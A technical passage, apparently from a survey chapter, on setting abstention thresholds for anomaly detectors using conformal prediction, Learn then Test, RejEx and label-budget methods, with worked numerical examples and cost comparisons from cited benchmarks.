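### Thresholds from ranked scores

Suppose a calibration set contains 99 anomalies and a new anomaly arrives. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being the lowest. An operator who sets L to the lowest of the 99 calibration scores will therefore miss a new anomaly with probability 1%, regardless of the score distribution or how poor the detector is.

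In general, with n₁ labelled anomalies, n₀ labelled normal inputs and a tolerated error rate α, the thresholds are

L = the anomaly score with rank ⌊(n₁ + 1)α⌋, counting from the lowest

U = the normal score with rank ⌊(n₀ + 1)α⌋, counting from the highest

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A new anomaly then scores below L with probability at most α, and a new normal input scores above U with probability at most α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call this class-conditional conformal prediction and credit the proof to Vovk. Other papers call it Mondrian. The two classes can have different values of α. In the worked example, the band from 1.0 to 2.33 corresponds to 2.3% for anomalies and 1% for normal inputs.

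Conformal prediction gives each input a set of plausible labels. Write 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous. The set includes 1 if the score is at least L, and 0 if the score is at most U. The 15-dataset benchmark *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* turns the four possible sets into actions:

- {0}: label the input normal;
- {1}: label it anomalous;
- {0,1}: defer, because both labels are plausible;
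- the empty set: defer, because neither label is plausible.

The detector misses an anomaly only when the set is {0}. That requires a score below L, so the false negative rate is at most α.

When both thresholds apply to the same score, only one kind of deferral can occur. If L is below U, the inputs in between get {0,1}. If the detector separates the classes so well that U falls below L, the inputs in between get the empty set. The worked example, with 100,000 inputs and the same α for both classes, shows each case:

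| α | L | U | Set between the thresholds | Misses | False alarms | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.72 | 1.28 | empty | 43 | about 4,240 | about 5,700 |
| 0.067 | 1.50 | 1.50 | none | 67 | about 6,610 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 2.33 | {0,1} | 10 | 990 | about 24,000 |

Raising α from 0.067 to 0.10 makes the detector defer more and err less, the opposite of what an operator would expect from a looser limit. An operator who can tolerate a 10% rate of each type of error should use the single threshold at 1.5, which meets that limit without any reviews. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* treats an empty set as a sign of an atypical input, but with a single anomaly score, an empty set only shows that the score is in the middle range. An input unlike anything in the training data would normally score high and get the set {1}.

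The value of α therefore does not determine how often the detector is wrong when it commits to a label. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) works out that error rate from the shares of empty and single-label sets. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the error rate among single-label sets equals

(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

In the table, this is 4.5% for α = 0.10 and 1.3% for α = 0.01. The operator does not know these shares in advance. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) recommends fixing the thresholds first and then counting outcomes on a separate labelled audit set. This gives exact binomial confidence intervals for the abstention rate and each kind of error.

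Calibrating each class separately matters most when one class is rare. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, used software to check synthetic passport photographs against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and a uniform background, and to accept each photograph, reject it or ask for a retake. With one threshold per requirement, shared by both classes, and a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the true label about 90% of the time overall, but only 37% of the time for violations of one requirement. With a separate threshold for each class, the average for violations was between 89% and 92% on every requirement.

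At similar retake rates, the class-conditional method raised more false alarms than ordinary abstention rules tuned on the calibration set. When the researchers divided α by 14 so that all the checks would hold simultaneously, the system flagged nearly every photograph for a retake. The reason to choose conformal prediction is therefore its known limit on misses, which may come with more false alarms or more reviews.

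### Nine anomalies, or ninety-nine

The rank ⌊(n₁ + 1)α⌋ must be at least 1, which requires at least 1/α − 1 labelled anomalies, or 9 for α = 0.10 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer, L is minus infinity and the detector never labels anything normal. The same minimum applies to the number of labelled normal inputs used to set U. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the equivalent result that a conformal p-value, which measures how extreme an input is among n calibration cases, can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

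If 1% of inputs are anomalies, a random calibration set of 1,000 inputs contains fewer than nine anomalies about one time in three. Collecting 99 anomalies takes about 9,900 random inputs.

The guarantee for L concerns only anomalies, so the operator can use a file of past incidents instead of a random sample, provided that future anomalies are exchangeable with those on file. But the file contains only incidents that somebody noticed. If an earlier version of the detector raised the alarm, the recorded anomalies probably score higher than those it missed, and a threshold set from them will be too high.

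### An average over calibration sets

The conformal guarantee averages over future inputs and all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and its thresholds may be better or worse than average. Angelopoulos and Bates give a beta distribution for the true rate with a fixed calibration set.

With nine anomalies and α = 0.10, L is the lowest of nine scores. The share of future anomalies below L will exceed t only if none of the nine calibration anomalies is in the lowest-scoring share t of all anomalies, which has probability (1 − t)⁹. So 39% of operators with nine labelled anomalies will have more than 10% of future anomalies below L, and 13% will have more than 20%. With 1,000 labelled anomalies, the share below L is typically between 8% and 12%.

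Zwart's small-sample correction replaces the average guarantee with one about the thresholds in use. The operator chooses a second number, δ, and the correction uses a stricter rank so that the true rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. If α and δ are both 0.10, the minimum number of labelled anomalies rises from 9 to 22, because 22 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.10. With 100 labelled anomalies, the correction sets L at the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest, which the average guarantee would allow.

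### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a guarantee of the same form, with an α and a δ, for a much wider range of rules. Their method can limit several error rates at once, including rates such as selective risk that may go up and down as a threshold moves. It has five steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration data.
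2. For each candidate, state the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above α.
3. Compute a p-value for each null hypothesis. If a candidate makes k errors on n calibration cases, the exact binomial p-value is the probability of k or fewer errors in n cases when the true rate is α.
4. Reject the null hypotheses with small p-values, using a correction for the number of tests that keeps the probability of even one false rejection within δ. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates and rejects only when the p-value is at or below the result.
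5. Use any candidate whose null hypothesis was rejected.

The last step lets the operator pick the survivor that performs best on the same calibration data, because δ applies to all the survivors jointly. The proof assumes that calibration cases are independent draws from the distribution of future inputs, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

One of the paper's experiments used two thresholds together. The first decided whether a small photograph was too unlike the training data to classify, and the second decided which labels to include in the prediction set for each remaining photograph. The limits were 5% for wrongly rejecting a familiar photograph and 1% for leaving out the true label, with δ at 10%. The method used 8,000 calibration examples and a more efficient correction than Bonferroni. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen thresholds broke a limit about 10% of the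 time, so the method gave the stated protection without being much stricter than necessary.

### xLTT: testing pairs of thresholds

Estievenart and colleagues apply Learn then Test to the abstention band of an anomaly detector and call the result xLTT. They present it as an extension from one threshold to two, although the original method already allowed several. They contribute the application to anomaly scores and a rule for choosing among the threshold pairs that pass the tests.

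The procedure starts with m possible score values and forms every pair in which L is at most U. With 20 values, there are 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 pairs, including 20 in which L equals U and the detector never abstains. The null hypothesis for each pair is that its risk exceeds α. Estievenart and colleagues write this hypothesis with the empirical risk on the calibration set. This is presumably a notation error, since the empirical risk can be computed directly and only the true risk needs a test.

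They calculate p-values with the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which works for any average of losses between 0 and 1, and keep the pairs whose p-value is at most δ/210. Among these, they choose the pair with the lowest sum of false negative rate, false positive rate and abstention rate. If no pair qualifies, they set L to minus infinity and U to plus infinity, so the detector defers every case.

Full abstention is a realistic outcome. Zhou and Wang applied similar tests to detectors of faulty machine sounds that ranked an anomalous clip above a normal one at most 65% of the time. With error limits of up to 20%, every valid test made the detectors abstain on almost every clip.

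### Seventy-three labelled cases

Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. With 210 pairs, the p-value must be at most 0.1/210, or about 0.00048. For a pair with no errors on n labelled cases, the exact binomial p-value is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls that low at n = 73. A pair with one error needs 96 cases, and a pair with two needs 116. Two errors in 116 cases is an observed error rate of 1.7%, which is just low enough to establish that the true rate is within 10%.

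The number of cases required also depends on the inequality used. Hoeffding–Bentkus requires the same 73 for an error-free pair, but the older and simpler Hoeffding inequality requires 383. Zhou and Wang report nearly the same gap for 200 candidates, 73 cases against 380.

These cases must all belong to the class whose error rate is being limited. To limit the false positive rate, the operator needs 73 normal inputs, which are easy to find. To limit the false negative rate, the operator needs 73 anomalies, which means labelling about 7,300 random inputs if 1% are anomalous. With α at 0.01, the minimum is 762 anomalies.

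Much of this burden comes from the Bonferroni correction, which ignores the order of the thresholds. The false negative rate depends only on L and never falls as L rises, so an operator can test the lowest L first and work upwards, stopping at the first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this fixed-sequence testing and show that each test can use the whole of δ if the order is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. Certifying an L that misses no calibration anomalies then takes 22 anomalies instead of 73. If the operator tests U in the same way and gives each threshold half of δ, so that both limits hold together, the minimum is 29 cases of each class.

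For a 10% limit on misses and δ = 0.1, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Meaning of the 10% limit | Labelled anomalies needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional conformal prediction | holds on average over calibration sets | 9 |
| The same with Zwart's correction | holds for the threshold in use, with probability 90% | 22 |
| Learn then Test in a fixed sequence | holds for every surviving threshold, with probability 90% | 22 |
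| Learn then Test with Bonferroni, 210 pairs | holds for every surviving pair, with probability 90% | 73 |

### Controlling false positives alone

Estievenart and colleagues ran xLTT in two separate experiments, one using the false positive rate as the risk and the other using F1. A detector that labels everything normal has a false positive rate of zero, so it passes any test of that rate given enough normal calibration cases. Only the final choice by lowest sum rules it out, and that choice does not guarantee anything about missed anomalies.

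The sum has another drawback. Using F₀, F₁ and γ as before, and writing D(t) for F₀(t) − F₁(t), it rearranges to

1 − (1 − γ) D(L) − γ D(U)

D measures how well a threshold at t separates the two classes. The sum is lowest when L and U both equal the score where D is largest, in which case the detector never abstains. An abstention band appears only if that single threshold fails the test. If the test concerns false positives, U must then rise, but L stays the same.

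In the worked example, D is largest at 1.5. With a 10% limit on false positives and plenty of calibration data, xLTT would choose the single threshold at 1.5. With a 1% limit, L would stay at 1.5 and U would rise to about 2.33. The detector would then defer 5.8% of inputs and miss 67 anomalies, as many as it missed without abstaining.

The reason is that one percentage point is 1,000 reviews, 10 misses or 990 false alarms, so in the sum a miss counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as about one. At those costs, the two sides of the condition for a worthwhile band, c_r < (c_fn × c_fp) / (c_fn + c_fp), are equal for every value of γ. An operator with real cost estimates should use them to choose among the surviving pairs.

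Learn then Test can provide the missing guarantee by testing both error rates for each pair and using the larger of the two p-values, with no further correction. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) studies the corresponding learning problem of abstaining as little as possible while keeping each class's error rate within its own limit. In the worked example, limits of 1% on both rates give the band from 0.67 to 2.33, which reduces misses from 67 to 10 and raises the abstention rate from 5.8% to 24%.

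### F1 is not an average

The Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality applies to an average of per-case losses. The false positive rate is such an average, because each normal input counts as 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise. F1, however, is a ratio of counts, and a single case can change it substantially.

On 1,000 labelled cases that include 10 anomalies, a detector that finds nine anomalies, misses one and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 18/20, or 0.90. If it misses one more, F1 drops to 16/19, or 0.84. One case can change an average of 1,000 losses between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001, and the inequality relies on that limit.

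Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any risk for which a valid p-value exists. Estievenart and colleagues claim guarantees for "any chosen risk function" but give no separate p-value for F1. F1 stayed within its limit in their experiments, but the theorem they cite does not guarantee this.

Whether F1 exceeds a target f can be tested validly by scoring each case 2(1 − f) if it is an anomaly the detector found, −f if it is a miss or false alarm, and 0 otherwise. F1 on the labelled inputs exceeds f exactly when the average score is above zero. Because this is an average over cases, a concentration inequality applies after rescaling. When anomalies are rare, nearly every case scores zero, so the test would need a large calibration set.

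### One validation set, used twice

Guarantees of either kind normally require calibration data that was not used to build the detector. Estievenart and colleagues describe separate validation and calibration sets, but in their experiments they saved data by using one set both to decide when to stop training and then to set the thresholds. Early stopping keeps the version of the model that does best on the validation set, so it tends to do slightly worse on new data than on that set.

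Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, confirm that this double use breaks exchangeability. To fix this, they save about 100 versions of the model during training and, for each new input, pick the version with the lowest total loss on the held-out data and the new input together. This treats the new input the same way as every held-out case when choosing the version, which restores exchangeability and makes the conformal p-value valid. They found that the uncorrected practice often performed about as well, especially with large datasets. The double use at the solar plants may therefore have done little harm, but it removes the formal guarantee.

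### Cases that come in groups

Estievenart and colleagues describe the solar camera images as non-stationary and dependent on time. The cameras record an image every one to five minutes, so 73 consecutive images cover between one and six hours. An error-free run of 73 could come from a single calm day and would be much weaker evidence than 73 independent images.

Photographs of the same person raise a similar problem. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova had about 14 or 15 images of each person, so they kept each person's images in the same part of the data so that no face appeared in both the calibration and test data. They still had to assume that the images were exchangeable. For a solar plant, the equivalent would be to split the data by day.

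Zhou and Wang measured the effect of leaving whole groups out of the calibration set. They simulated six groups with different error rates and score distributions and set δ at 10%. When they mixed all the groups at random, the two tightest tests exceeded the error limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same tests exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials.

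With real machine sounds, almost all the failures came from valves, the machine type on which the detector performed worst. At an error limit of 40%, one test failed in 63% of the runs where the new machines included valves and in none of the other runs.

Even without new groups, a limit on the average error rate allows errors to cluster. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that, in general, no method can guarantee the limit for every individual input. If the detector cannot recognise one in ten anomalies because they are of a particular kind, it can miss all of them and still stay within a 10% limit.

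An operator who knows the groups can calibrate on each one separately and use the strictest threshold. In Zhou and Wang's simulation with a 10% limit, this cut the failures of the exact binomial test from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

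## Setting the band without labelled anomalies

Setting a 10% limit on misses requires at least nine labelled anomalies, even with the least demanding method, and many operators have none. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis point out in *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions* that nobody lets expensive equipment break down just to record a failure. Stradiotti, Perini and Davis note in *Combining Active Learning and Learning to Reject for Anomaly Detection* that an expert may have to inspect thousands of inputs to find a single anomaly.

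Unsupervised detectors learn from unlabelled data, but they still need a threshold. According to *DQS* (2025), many papers on unsupervised detection use labelled data to set this threshold, which technically makes their methods supervised.

### What can stand in for labels

The usual substitute is the contamination factor, which sets how many inputs the detector flags. Historical failure rates sometimes supply the figure, but Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, report that the figure is rarely available in security operations. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), the researchers could not get it even from labels, because they were trying to find out which labels were wrong. They could not justify any single contamination factor, so they reported results for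 a range.

Assuming the wrong contamination rate can greatly increase false alarms. In the worked example of 100,000 inputs, an operator who assumes 5% contamination when the true figure is 1% sets the threshold at about 1.73 instead of 2.67. False alarms rise from about 370 to 4,100, although misses fall to about 100.

Synthetic anomalies are another substitute for labelled ones, but they can make a detector worse if they are unrealistic or look just like normal inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior* (Perini et al., 2025) therefore scores the quality of each synthetic anomaly by how uncertain a detector is about it. On 40 datasets, this score beat 12 adapted measures of data quality in most cases.

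Some operators avoid the contamination factor by training only on data they believe to be normal and setting the threshold at the highest training score. Any anomaly hidden in that data pushes the threshold too high. Masakuna and colleagues developed a way to remove such anomalies before training without knowing how many there are. Their method raised F1 by an average of 11.2% across eight detectors and ten security datasets.

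These substitutes help to place a single threshold, but an abstention band also needs a measure of how doubtful each label is.

### ExCeeD: would the label survive a new training set?

A calibrated probability would measure that doubt, but calibration needs labels. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis proposed measuring stability instead. Their method, ExCeeD, estimates how often an input would get the same label if the operator drew a new training set of the same size from the same population and set the threshold again.

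Suppose the detector has n training inputs, t of which score at or below the new input. The probability that the new input gets the label "anomalous" is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n(1 − γ) + 1 to i = n

where p = (1 + t)/(2 + n).

Here p estimates the chance that a randomly drawn training input scores no higher than the new one. It is close to t/n, the input's rank among the training scores. The added 1 and 2 come from a Bayesian estimate that initially treats every value of p as equally likely, and they prevent p from being exactly 0 or 1.

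C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly i of the n redrawn scores are no higher than the new input's score. The sum starts at n(1 − γ) + 1 because the threshold flags the top γn training scores, so the new input reaches it only if fewer than γn redrawn scores exceed its own.

Perini and Davis compute confidence as |2P − 1|, which is 0 when the two labels are equally likely and 1 when the label would never change.

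Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis use the name "outlier probability" for p, which is only a rank. An input with the median score has p = 0.5, even if only 1% of the data are anomalies and the input is almost certainly normal. The formula also varies only the detector's threshold, whereas real retraining changes the scoring function too.

To see whether this simplification matters, the researchers retrained three kinds of detector on 1,000 random subsets of the training data from each of 21 datasets, and counted how often each test input kept its label. Across these 63 comparisons, ExCeeD had the lowest average error of the nine methods tested. The second-best method was to assume that labels never change. ExCeeD beat it in 52 comparisons, with a mean squared error of 0.020 against 0.027. The gap is narrow because few inputs lie close enough to the threshold for their labels to change.

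ExCeeD gives an odd result for detectors trained only on normal data, where γ is 0 and the threshold is the highest training score. An input that scores above all the training data gets P = ((n + 1)/(n + 2))ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows. The detector labels the input anomalous, but ExCeeD gives that label a probability of only about 37%. A more extreme score doesn't raise the probability, because the formula uses only the score's rank among the training scores.

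### RejEx: a constant cut-off

Perini and Davis's method, RejEx, abstains whenever the confidence is at or below

1 − 2e^(−T)

where T is a number of at least 4 that the operator chooses. This means abstaining when P lies between e^(−T) and 1 − e^(−T), so neither label is nearly certain to survive a redraw. P rises with the score, so these inputs form a single band around the threshold.

Before any new input arrives, the operator can estimate the abstention rate by calculating the share of training scores inside the band. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, about the same share of their scores will fall inside it.

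Perini and Davis also prove an upper bound on the abstention rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. They use Hoeffding's inequality to find a wider band that must contain the real one, then add 2√(ln(2/δ)/2n) to allow for chance variation in the training scores. For n = 1,000, γ = 0.05, T = 32 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 26%, while the estimated abstention rate is 10.6%.

For the expected cost per input, let A be the share of training scores below the band and B the share below its upper edge. The bound is

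min(γ, A) × c_fn + (1 − B) × c_fp + (B − A) × c_r

The first term counts every anomaly as a miss, unless the detector labels fewer inputs normal than there are anomalies. The second counts every automatic alarm as false, and the third is the cost of reviews. Without labels, these worst cases are hard to improve on. But A is nearly always larger than γ, so the bound is at least γ × c_fn, the cost of labelling everything normal, and therefore can't show that the detector is worth using.

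### How much T matters

Perini and Davis set T to 32 in their experiments and remark that other values would make little difference. The cut-offs are indeed close, at 0.963 for T = 4 and within 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 1 for T = 32, but the bands are not. With 1,000 training inputs and a contamination factor of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Rank among training scores | Probability of "anomalous" | Confidence | T = 4 | T = 32 |
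|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 2 in a billion | almost 1 | normal | defer |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | defer | defer |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.14 | defer | defer |
| 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.998 | anomalous | defer |
| 0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 | anomalous | anomalous |

At T = 4, the band runs from rank 0.936 to 0.964 and contains about 2.9% of inputs. At T = 32, it runs from 0.881 to 0.987 and contains about 10.6%. Raising T from 4 to 32 therefore increases the reviewers' workload by a factor of 3.7.

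At T = 32 the cut-off is also hard to justify as a measure of doubt, and the setting mainly widens the band. RejEx still defers an input at rank 0.90, even though its label would change in only about two redraws out of a billion.

When anomalies are rare, the band can lose its upper edge. With 1,000 training inputs and a contamination factor of 0.01, even an input that scores above all the training data has about a one in ten million chance of being labelled normal after a redraw. That chance is far larger than e^(−32), so RejEx defers roughly the top 5% of inputs and never raises an automatic alarm. By the formula, RejEx can label an input anomalous at T = 32 only if the expected number of anomalies in the training data is at least 17. Six of the 34 datasets in Perini and Davis's own experiment fall below that number.

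### The first experiment

Perini and Davis found no earlier research on abstention in unsupervised anomaly detection. They tested RejEx with 12 detectors on five splits of each of 34 public datasets, which included medical, financial and image data, for a total of 2,040 runs. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each miss or false alarm and a penalty of γ, the dataset's contamination factor, to each review.

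RejEx lowered the average cost per input from 0.148 without abstention to 0.121, a reduction that Perini and Davis report as about 19%. It also beat six other ways of setting the band without labels. Its average cost was about 5% lower than that of the closest competitor, which trained a second detector by treating the first one's labels as true. The estimated abstention rate was almost identical to the actual rate, except on small datasets.

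The researchers then used the training labels to pick the cut-off with the lowest cost. This version abstained on 11.4% of inputs, compared with 12.9% for RejEx, and RejEx's cost was only 0.6% higher. Both versions ranked inputs by stability, so the comparison shows that labels would hardly have improved the cut-off, but not how much they would have helped with a better measure of doubt.

The cost settings make the 19% saving less impressive. If a miss costs 1 and a review costs γ, the contamination factor, then labelling every input normal costs γ per input on average, and so does deferring every input. The contamination factors of the 34 datasets average 0.108, so either rule would have cost less on average than RejEx, which cost 0.121. The detectors were poor, missing roughly two thirds of the anomalies. This follows from their average error of 0.148, because they flagged about as many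 inputs as there were anomalies.

Perini and Davis also tried other costs. When a false alarm cost 10 and a miss 1, RejEx lowered the cost of isolation forest, a common detector, from 0.808 to 0.477, but labelling everything normal would have cost 0.108. The experiment is good evidence that stability is a better guide than the other label-free measures, and that abstention helps an operator committed to using one of these detectors. The operator would still need labels to decide whether to use the detector at all.

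Perini and Davis list two further limits of RejEx. It can't account for some anomalies being more costly than others, and it always abstains on some inputs, which raised the cost of using an accurate detector in about 5% of the experiments.

### Why the band shrinks as data grow

As the training set grows, redrawing it moves the threshold less, so fewer labels would change. Perini and Davis prove that both edges of the band converge to rank 1 − γ. The band's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training inputs, so 100 times as much data makes it about a tenth as wide. At γ = 0.05 and T = 32, the abstention rate falls from 10.6% with 1,000 training inputs to about 1% with 100,000.

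The overlap between normal inputs and anomalies doesn't shrink with more training data. If an operator applies RejEx with T = 32 to the worked example, using 100,000 training inputs and the correct contamination factor of 1%, the band runs from a score of about 2.52 to 2.85 and contains about 480 inputs. The detector still misses about 320 anomalies and raises about 220 false alarms. With costs of 100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a review, the best band contained 4,660 inputs and left 103 misses. More training data would take RejEx's band even further from the best one.

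Stability therefore measures sampling uncertainty, which comes from having seen only some of the data, not the chance that a label is wrong. Fraud that always scores like an ordinary payment gets the same wrong label whichever training set is drawn, so the confidence is close to 1. A wrong contamination factor can also produce wrong labels with high confidence. If the operator in the example assumes 5%, RejEx raises about 3,600 high-confidence false alarms above its band.

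*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the general theory behind this distinction. It splits a predictor's expected loss on an input into a part due to randomness and a part due to limited data, called the regret. The predictor abstains when the regret exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose ample data show that an input has exactly a 50% chance of being an anomaly. The chance of error is 0.5, but no other predictor could do better, so the regret is zero and the predictor assigns a label.

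In a test on simulated data whose noise varied from input to input, abstaining on regret and abstaining on total expected loss gave nearly the same results when there were few training examples. As the training set grew, noise came to make up most of the total expected loss, and only the regret rule still picked out the inputs for which there was too little data.

That rule suits decisions about where to collect more data, but it leaves out many of the cases most worth deferring, which an expert with other information can settle and more data cannot. RejEx is narrower still, since it covers only uncertainty about the position of the threshold, not about the true label.

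Other measures of confidence can fail in the same way. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found that some methods are most often wrong where they are most confident. Combining stability with other evidence is one partial remedy. For clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups, *Assigning Confidence* (2026) combines how consistently repeated runs place a point in the same group with how well the point fits there geometrically. A point that always lands in the same group but fits it badly can then get a low score. The fit still depends on an assumption about what groups look like, and the paper suggests calibrating the scores with a small labelled set.

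### Spending a small budget of labels

An operator who can obtain some labels has to decide whether to use them to improve the detector or to set the abstention band. For the first purpose, active learning picks the training inputs whose labels are likely to improve the detector most, usually those near the decision boundary. For the second, labels show where the detector makes mistakes. Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis (2023), in *How to Allocate your Label Budget?*, explain why labels chosen for one purpose serve the other badly. Labels from near the boundary overrepresent the detector's hardest cases, so they give a misleading estimate of its error rate. A random sample gives a fair estimate but consists mostly of easy normal inputs, which do little to improve the detector.

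Their method, BALLAD, divides the labelling budget into rounds. It first collects one batch of labels for training and one for setting the band. It then measures how much each batch changed the system's output, either the probabilities of "anomalous" or the probabilities of abstaining, and uses the next batch for whichever purpose produced the larger change. This assumes that a large change is an improvement, which need not be true.

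On 18 datasets, BALLAD's average penalty was 0.043 per input, again counting 1 for each error and γ for each review. The average was 0.055 when all the labels were used for training and 0.054 when they were all used for abstention. Labelling every input normal would have given about 0.046, so only BALLAD's mixed strategy did better.

The best use of the labels depended on the detector. On three datasets, using all of them to set abstention gave the lowest cost. The detector there ranked an anomaly above a normal input only 57% of the time, little better than chance, and training on labels did not help it. On five other datasets, where it ranked the anomaly higher 88% of the time, using all the labels for training did as well as BALLAD or better.

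Stradiotti, Perini and Davis refined the idea in 2024 with a method called SADAL. They argue that labelling a training input inside the abstention band is largely wasted effort, because the detector will defer similar inputs anyway. SADAL therefore selects training inputs to label from just outside the band. It sets the thresholds using inputs spread evenly across the range of predicted probabilities, which finds more anomalies than a random sample.

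On 25 datasets, including two of ice forming on wind turbine blades, SADAL's cost was about 10% lower than when the label budget was split equally between training and abstention, 11% lower than when it all went to abstention, and 13% lower than when it all went to training. Its cost was 50% lower than that of training with no abstention, so being able to abstain mattered much more than how the labels were divided. Forcing the band to be symmetric around a probability of 0.5, instead of setting a separate threshold for each class, raised the cost by more than 44%.

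The two experiments gave conflicting results when false alarms and misses had unequal costs. In the 2023 experiment, using the whole budget for abstention was best at larger budgets when a false alarm cost ten times as much as a miss, and BALLAD was best when misses cost more. In the 2024 experiment, SADAL was clearly best when false alarms cost 20 times as much as misses, with a cost of 0.343 against 0.488 for the runner-up. When misses cost 20 times as much, using the whole budget for abstention was slightly better, at 0.890 against 0.913. The studies used different detectors, and Stradiotti and colleagues attribute their result to a detector that missed many anomalies, so neither ranking can safely be applied to another system.

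The labelling budgets were also large. SADAL's final budget was 30% of the training and validation data, or 2,400 labels for a dataset of 10,000 inputs. If 5% of inputs are anomalies, a random sample of that size would contain about 120 anomalies, which is enough for most of the guarantees that a labelled calibration set can provide.

Theory suggests that abstention can reduce the number of labels needed. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents an active learning algorithm that can abstain for a penalty slightly smaller than that of a random guess. The number of labels it needs to come within ε of the best achievable error grows only as a power of log(1/ε), which is exponentially fewer than methods that must always answer need. The algorithm is also guaranteed to abstain only where the two labels are almost equally likely, which suits only operators for whom all errors are equally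 serious.

A simpler model can also learn from fewer labels. Bleakley et al. (2026), in *Supervised Score Aggregation for Active Anomaly Detection*, run several unsupervised detectors and train a classifier on their scores instead of on the raw data. In their trials, this usually beat methods that use a weighted sum of the scores.

A system that defers cases also collects labels as it runs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* cites work by Réveillard and colleagues (2026) in which each costly consultation with an expert supplies a labelled example that improves later predictions. But an anomaly detector with an abstention band gets all of these labels from inside the band, where SADAL's designers expect them to improve the detector least. The operator still has to pay for some labels from outside the band, including labels for a random sample of the inputs that the detector classified as normal.

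## Benchmarks with labelled anomalies: rare classes, costs and reviewers

When every anomaly in a dataset has a label, researchers can count the anomalies a rule catches and the cases it defers, and estimate what the errors and reviews would cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal tested conformal prediction on 15 public datasets in which the rare class made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. On each dataset, they ran seven kinds of model with three calibration settings (raw probabilities and two ways of adjusting them) and ten random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs.

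### Coverage of the rare class

The target in each run was for prediction sets to contain the true label 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction, which uses one threshold for both classes, covered only 30.5% of rare cases on average. Class-conditional prediction, with a separate threshold for each class, covered 92.2% of them, but it deferred 38.3% of all cases.

One of the datasets has 76,000 records from Scania heavy trucks, each with 170 sensor features, and 1.7% of the records are failures of the air-pressure system. With models built from many small decision trees, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 0.8% of the failures. It can miss nearly every failure and still meet a 90% coverage target, because that target allows errors on 10% of all records. Class-conditional conformal prediction covered 89.8% of failures and sent 34.1% of cases to technicians. Over the whole dataset,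 that would be about 25,900 inspections for some 1,300 failures, or about 20 inspections per failure.

The share of failures that the detector labelled normal could be much lower than 99.2%, because some of the failures outside the 0.8% may have received an empty set. An empty set counts against coverage, but the rule sends the case to a technician. An accurate model can reach 90% coverage overall with a strict threshold, which gives many doubtful cases an empty set.

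### What the deferrals cost

Singh and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 10 and a false alarm at 1. They compared class-conditional prediction, a "cost-controlled" version of it that deferred 71.9% of cases, and a single threshold chosen to suit the costs. The table gives their published costs per case and adds the cost of reviews, assuming that the published figures exclude it and that reviewers are always right.

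| Rule | Cases deferred | Published cost | With reviews at 0.25 | With reviews at 0.5 | With reviews at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, never defer | 0% | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Class-conditional | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.239 | 0.335 | 0.526 |
| Cost-controlled | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.201 | 0.381 | 0.740 |
| Defer everything (for comparison) | 100% | – | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

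The published costs appear to exclude reviews. If each review cost even 0.03, reviews alone would add about 0.022 per case to the cost-controlled version, more than its entire published cost. If reviews were free and reviewers were perfect, deferring every case would cost nothing, so a low cost that excludes reviews is weak evidence for any rule.

On this reading, class-conditional prediction breaks even with never deferring when a review costs (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, or about 0.51. The cost-controlled version breaks even at about 0.44, and it has the lowest total cost of the three tested rules only when a review costs less than about 0.36. Above 0.51, the operator does best without reviewers.

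A band set from the costs could do better. If the probabilities are accurate, the condition derived earlier implies that some reviews are worthwhile whenever a review costs less than 10/11, or about 0.91. The class-conditional band is based on a 10% limit on errors and ignores the costs, so it includes many cases that are not worth reviewing.

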